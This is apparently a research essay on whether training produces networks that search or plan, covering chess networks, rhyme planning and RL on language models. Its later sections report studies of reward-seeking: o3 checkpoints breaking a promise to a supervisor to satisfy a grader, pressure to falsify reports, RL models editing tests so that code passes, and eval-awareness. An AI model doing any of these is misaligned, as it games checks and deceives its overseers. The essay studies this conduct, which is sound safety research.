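Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network appeared to process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and to consider more than one sequence of moves, though how far ahead it looked depended heavily on the position. This does not show whether the network scores those sequences against each other.

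Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network solves partway through its computation and then gets wrong in its final output. The look-ahead works in these cases, but learned preferences about which moves are usually good override it. A program like this is partly an optimizer and partly a fixed policy.

The Leela result is less surprising than the Sokoban one because of how Leela was trained. Its network learned from games in which a tree search chose the moves, so its task was close to predicting the results of a search. Doing a small search of its own could plausibly help a network that has to imitate a search in one pass.

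### Networks that fit a model to their input

The transformers that von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues studied in 2023 have a clearer criterion but do nothing like planning. After learning to predict simple sequences, they appeared to fit a small linear model to the part they had seen and use it to predict what comes next.

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built the idea into a language model on purpose. For each word, the network computes a list of numbers k, which serves as a label, and another list v, which holds the content to recall. A special layer then finds the table of numbers Φ that minimizes

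Σ w · |v − Φk|² + a penalty on large values in Φ,

where the sum runs over the words so far and w gives some of them less weight. The layer improves Φ step by step until the remaining error is small enough, so it spends more steps on some passages than on others.

Models with this layer and 140 million to 1 billion parameters predicted text better than comparable recurrent networks and transformers. They were worse than transformers at recalling specific details from earlier in a text, and the extra steps take more computation each time the model runs.

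Engineers designed the optimizer into MesaNet, so the result supports premise 2, that the space of networks contains useful optimizers, but gives no evidence that training would find them. The layer also adjusts one candidate until it fits, without comparing it with others, and its best Φ has an exact formula. Sourbut objected to calling the formula for fitting a line a search, and would presumably object to calling this one too.

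### Planned rhymes in language models

A language model learns to predict the next word and has no explicit objective to plan. But in 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. At the end of the first line of a couplet, the model's activations already represented words that could end the second. When the researchers suppressed the representation of one of these words or inserted that of a different word, the model often wrote a line that led naturally to the new ending.

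*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) repeats the finding on open-weight models. It describes the behaviour as an early commitment that the model does not reverse. If this is right, the model chooses an ending and then works towards it, which is a kind of planning, but it may never try out several lines and keep the best.

In the same study, methods that read or change one direction in the model's main stream of activations worked for recalled facts but failed for planned rhymes. More detailed methods, which break the activations into many separate features and trace how attention moves information, found the plans. A failure to find plans may therefore reflect the limits of the researchers' tools.

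*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Hanna and Ameisen, studies Qwen-3 models of different sizes, up to 14 billion parameters. Larger models planned more, and during training, planning appeared sooner on common tasks than on rare ones. In successful cases, features for the planned word often activated others that prepared the way for it. But the models did not use one mechanism for all planning tasks, and Hanna and Ameisen describe the resulting abilities as piecemeal.

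This counts against Wentworth's prediction that a program reuses one general search procedure for every subproblem, at least for models of this size on fairly simple tasks. The models seem to use a collection of local tricks instead, some of which concern words a few steps ahead. The rhyme studies show that a model represents a future word and that this affects what it writes. None has yet shown that the model compares alternatives by a criterion, which the 2019 definition requires.

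### Networks that rely on narrow rules

The schoolbook method for adding two numbers is short and general and needs no search, so an outer search that strongly favoured short programs ought to find it. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that several language models used a different method. Most of the computation for short sums took place in a small share of their neurons, each of which responded to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range. Together, these neurons usually produced the right answer, though none did so alone.

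A much smaller program space can give a different result. In *Emergent Models*, Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search on tiny systems in which a row or grid of cells repeatedly updates itself by a local rule. Some of these systems, with 20 to 300 adjustable numbers, computed simple arithmetic functions exactly, well beyond the range of their training examples. They have no room for a large collection of special cases, and they can repeat a step as often as necessary. The short method they found was again a direct one. The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but their results fit the earlier evidence that a large network is under little pressure to find the short method.

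Reasoning in several steps need not involve search either. In 2024 Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues traced how a small transformer finds a path through a tree, a branching diagram in which every point except the root has exactly one parent. The network works backwards from the goal, and because each point has only one parent, it can find the path without evaluating alternatives. A probe would find future steps represented in the network, and altering them would probably change its answer, so it could pass two of the usual tests for planning without being an optimizer.

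Older language models often chose badly when reasoning forwards through a proof that could branch in several directions. Ma and Sojoudi cite a 2023 study by Saparov and He that called them "greedy reasoners" for this reason. A greedy reasoner takes the step that looks best now without checking where it leads, as a fixed policy would. But a network that searches only a few steps ahead would also fail on long branches, and Ma and Sojoudi's proof that more layers allow a longer look-ahead fits that explanation equally well.

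## Testing the argument on language models trained by reinforcement learning

A greedy reasoner could do better if it wrote down a step, noticed that it didn't lead to a solution, and went back to try another. Developers now train language models to reason at length in writing, mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model gets a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths question or a programming task with tests. It writes several attempts, each with a long chain of reasoning, and an automatic grader scores them. Training then makes the reasoning in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

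These conditions suit the argument unusually well. The problems are numerous and varied, as premise 3 requires, and the model writes out its intermediate steps, so the number of layers in the network no longer limits how long a search can be.

The grader usually scores only the answer, so the model gets credit for any method that works. In a discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one contributor argues that rewarding outcomes therefore strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving outcomes. Another replies that this depends on how developers write the reward, since a grader could withhold credit for a good outcome if the model reached it by unacceptable reasoning.

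The main complication is that, before reinforcement learning starts, a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including many passages in which people try an idea, find a mistake and start again. The Sokoban network had no such examples to learn from. If a language model searches, reinforcement learning may have produced the search or only made an existing behavior more common.

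### Backtracking and checking

The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in its report on DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the model used the required format. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the model's reasoning became much longer, and the model began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches.

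A model may try one approach, reject it after a check, and keep a second approach that passes. It is then an optimizer by the 2019 definition if we count the whole run and the check determines what the model keeps. The text alone doesn't establish that the check has this effect, because a model could write "wait, let me check" and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

Written search also can't cover many options by trying them one at a time. In the game Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Any two numbers can give six results, because the order matters for subtraction and division. With four numbers there are at most 3,888 ways to combine them all, and with six there are about 21 million. If each try takes 20 tokens, a model that writes 32,000 tokens can make 1,600 tries, which covers about 41% of the combinations for four numbers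 but less than 0.01% for six. Picking the best of 1,600 options provides fewer than 11 bits of optimization.

A model that regularly solves the larger game must therefore try promising combinations first or rule out many at once. Picking out the promising ones is amortized work in Millidge's sense, so long written reasoning probably resembles AlphaGo more than brute force. Researchers could measure how much the search adds by using puzzles that give no clue about which option to try first, and checking whether the model's success rate falls once the options outnumber the tries it has room for.

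### What was already in the text

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), used Countdown to study where these habits come from. They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked fairly often, whereas Llama rarely did.

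They then trained Llama on examples of these habits before starting reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well if they showed the same habits. Llama also improved much more after further training on ordinary mathematical text that the researchers had selected and rewritten to contain more of these habits.

Reachability clearly limits reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. A model that never backtracks therefore never gets credit for backtracking. The chess network that Miłosz and colleagues trained by self-play had a similar limitation. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the general pattern "rich-get-richer", in which the strategies a model happens to explore early can determine which solution it learns.

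In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model solutions that its base model couldn't already produce. They let each model attempt a problem k times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the base models they started from. With many attempts, such as 256, the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

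A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the 2% to 60%, someone who asks once will see a large improvement, even though the base model could already find the solution. If training also lowers the success rate on another problem from 2% to zero, the model can solve fewer problems in 256 attempts than it could before. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made the model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

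Later work gives reinforcement learning a somewhat larger role. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that it can train a model to use different strategies from the pre-training data for different problems, instead of one strategy for all of them. It also improves the strategies themselves, but this sometimes contributes less than choosing among them. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* notes that the ideas behind RLVR are older than the models that made it famous. Several sources suggest that RLVR became practical for reasoning only around 2024, when base models had become good enough.

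*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) examines tasks on which training cannot draw the required behaviour out of the base model. On these tasks in particular, the model's written reasoning drifts into strange and seemingly nonsensical language. Koller proves that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) permits unlimited drift, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, does not. Developers also cannot limit the drift without limiting the model's expected reward.

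Reinforcement learning therefore does more than repeat what the base model could already do. But the model's text is hardest to read in the cases where training is most likely to have found a new method, which makes it hardest to tell there whether the method compares options.

How this evidence bears on the argument depends on what we count as the outer search. If we include pre-training, then training did return models that search in writing, but they learned partly from people who were searching. The same reservation applies to the chess networks that learned from a tree search. If we count only reinforcement learning, most of the evidence is that selection on outcomes keeps and strengthens search when the starting model already does a little of it.

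### Two strategies in competition

Premise 3 implies that varied training should favour strategies that work on every task over tricks that work on only one kind. Researchers have developed this prediction furthest for reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader will reward and acts on that reasoning. Such a model can use the same approach on coding and maths tasks, because both have a grader.

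The starting point is the behavioral selection model, in which a pattern of reasoning becomes more common during training to the extent that it causes behaviour that training rewards. How common the pattern was at the start also affects whether it prevails. A "motivation" in this account is a way to predict what a language model will do, and doesn't have to correspond to any particular mechanism inside the network.

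The LessWrong post *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a mathematical model. It divides the model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking and those that do not. For each training environment (a type of task with its own grader), three quantities matter:

- p is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking.
- s is the average reward of the attempts that do, called the reward-seeking skill.
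- l is the average reward of the attempts that do not, called the local skill because it consists of habits that may be useful only in that environment.

The expected reward is then

p · s + (1 − p) · l.

The difference s − l is the skill gap. If it is positive, reward-seeking attempts score better and training makes them more common. When training follows the slope of expected reward, each step changes the log-odds of p in proportion to

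p(1 − p)(s − l).

Suppose s is 0.6 and l is 0.4. At p = 1%, this comes to about 0.002, and at p = 50% it is 0.05, about 25 times as much. A rare strategy therefore spreads very slowly at first, even if it is much better. Meanwhile, the model gets nearly all its practice without reward-seeking, so its local skill improves and the gap may close before reward-seeking becomes common.

A skill's learnability is how quickly it improves with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves quickly enough to soon overtake the local skill.

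Adding environments changes the outcome through transfer. If a model learns in one environment that thinking about the grader increases its reward, it may think about the grader more often in others. Local skills may transfer very little, since a trick for one kind of test file is useless for geometry. Each additional environment then helps reward-seeking spread to the others but doesn't improve the local skills used there. The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training.

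A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose the skill gap starts at 0.2 and local practice closes it steadily over 1,000 steps, so it averages 0.1. While p, the frequency of reward-seeking, is small, each step lowers 1/p by about the size of the gap, so a single environment can lower 1/p by about 100 in total. If p starts at 2%, 1/p is only 50, so reward-seeking can become common. If p starts at 0.1%, 1/p falls only from 1,000 to 900 before the gap closes, and reward-seeking stays rare.

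| Starting probability of reward-seeking | 1/p at the start | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 90 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | about 10,000 |

When reward-seeking starts out rare, making it ten times rarer raises the critical diversity about tenfold. *Physics of RL* likewise finds a nearly straight line when it plots critical diversity against the starting probability on log-log axes. It also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ from one another, with more transfer between similar ones. Reward-seeking again increases with diversity, on the assumptions that it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

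The post notes that much of its discussion applies equally to other patterns of reasoning that help in a large enough part of training, so we could use the same equations for search by letting p be the probability that the model searches. In the 2019 toy model, the outer search chose whichever use of its budget was best. Here it can miss a better strategy because that strategy was too rare at the start, and variety helps to overcome this.

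### Doubtful assumptions

*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model seriously and lists several unrealistic assumptions. The model treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, represents the tendency to seek reward with a single number, and adds up transfer from different environments. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help attempts that do think about it, although a language model that has learned to program could use that skill in both kinds of attempt. *Physics of RL* predicts that allowing such help would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

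A reader came to a less definite conclusion by adding a penalty for learning skills. If reward-seeking worked everywhere and nothing else did, training should favour it, since one skill would replace many. But if a model also needed the local skill in each environment to meet the grader's criteria, the reader thought that improving the local skill and leaving out the reasoning about the grader would incur a smaller penalty. This resembles Christiano's intuition that the smallest circuit would leave out any reasoning about whether to do its task.

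The same reader considered defining reward-seeking as whatever generalizes across environments, but rejected this because arithmetic also generalizes across them. So even if varied training favours general skills, many of those skills may have nothing to do with reward. Arithmetic isn't a search either, so the argument about optimizers has the same problem. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, restates the framework with a set of motivations competing in each type of task, which at least removes the need to sort every attempt into one of two groups.

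According to the post, researchers probably could not test the model on existing training runs, because too many things change at once. The post suggests training small groups of models in which researchers can measure, or even set, the skill gap and the amount of transfer. They could then add environments and see whether reward-seeking needs a smaller head start to win.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a more general approach called trait selection decomposition. This mathematical framework separates and measures the training pressures that make a model's trait more or less common. They report that it held up when they tested it on several training pipelines and models.

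Adding environments in *Physics of RL* also adds training. If total training were fixed, more environments would leave less practice for each local skill, as in the 2019 toy model, but a strategy that works everywhere could still benefit from all the training.

### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

A model that optimizes for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for what its developers intended when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

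They did this by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In another, the preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how often the two copies used double quotes:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership does.

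A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferences over the other party's. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no examples to imitate. The two parties' preferences had to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They trained 36 separate copies of each version. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Results changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely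 that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents.

In one of the higher-stakes tests that followed, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
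|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

As a check, the researchers measured two models that Redwood Research had separately trained by reinforcement learning. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests for their code. On one style feature, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in the cheating version of Kimi K2.5. None of the invented documents mentioned this kind of cheating, so the models had apparently learned something broader than one way of cheating.

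The increase during o3's training was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others, and it comes from a single run. The experiment varied how long the model trained but not how diverse its tasks were, so it supports the claim that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking but doesn't test the claim about diversity.

### A replication that found no effect

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. This is useful evidence that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking, but several explanations are possible. OpenAI's run may have been longer or more varied, or may have given a larger advantage to models that thought about the grader.

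The method may also have failed to detect an effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results. They warn that if a new model shows no gap, it may be unclear whether the model isn't reward-seeking or the documents didn't work. Models could often recall the invented facts when asked directly but did not always use them in a task.

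Reinforcement learning did change how a later version of Olmo reasons about its situation. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. The only difference was that one had about three more weeks of RLVR, and that model mentioned about twice as often that it might be under evaluation. Since the data were the same, more varied data can't explain the increase. But a model may notice that it is in a test without caring what the test rewards, so this doesn't contradict vigji's result.

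The absence of reward-seeking would also not rule out other motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all do as well as possible in training, and says there is no special reason to expect it over the others.

### Planning and thinking about reward

The experiments measure whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader, whereas the argument is about whether it searches. In the discussion under *Physics of RL*, a commenter objected that the post conflates whether an AI plans ahead with whether it treats the reward process as fixed or as part of the world it can act on. The commenter's example is an AI rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, for which all four combinations are possible.

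| | Acts on the reward process | Takes the reward process as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Carefully plans to take control of its own reward signal | Carefully plans to force the user to exercise |
| Does not plan ahead | Alters its reward slightly by accident, gets reinforced, and does it more | Pressures the user slightly by accident, gets reinforced, and does it more |

The post's author had replied to an earlier comment that the intended contrast was between a model that takes actions leading to high reward and one that thinks about the grading process and optimizes for it. This still combines the commenter's two distinctions, because a model can plan or think about grading without doing the other. For example, a chess program that searches ten moves ahead is planning, but it has no representation of who awards the win.

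The coding-style results show that reward-seeking may require little planning. A model could follow a fixed rule to use whatever style the grader prefers, look up which quotation marks it believes the grader prefers, and use them. Changing that belief would change its behaviour, and the grader gap would be large. The model would therefore be a reward-seeker, even though it followed a fixed policy and never compared two options.

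The promise-breaking test comes closer to showing search. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version of o3 considers admitting that it can't finish the task. It predicts that the tests would then fail and that the grader would mark this as a failure, so it decides to make the promise and break it. The model compares two actions by their predicted results and picks one by a criterion written in the transcript. If this reasoning caused the choice, that run meets the 2019 definition, although the search covers only two options and a different run might not include a search.

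Højmark and colleagues caution that models' written reasoning often does not closely match what they do. To test whether the comparison mattered, researchers could change the predicted result partway through the text. For example, they could have the model conclude that an honest answer would pass, and see whether it then keeps its promise. They would also need to rule out the simpler explanation that the model copies the last conclusion in the text. A more demanding test would give the model several unfamiliar plans whose results it has to work out, and check whether its choice follows those results when researchers change the situation.
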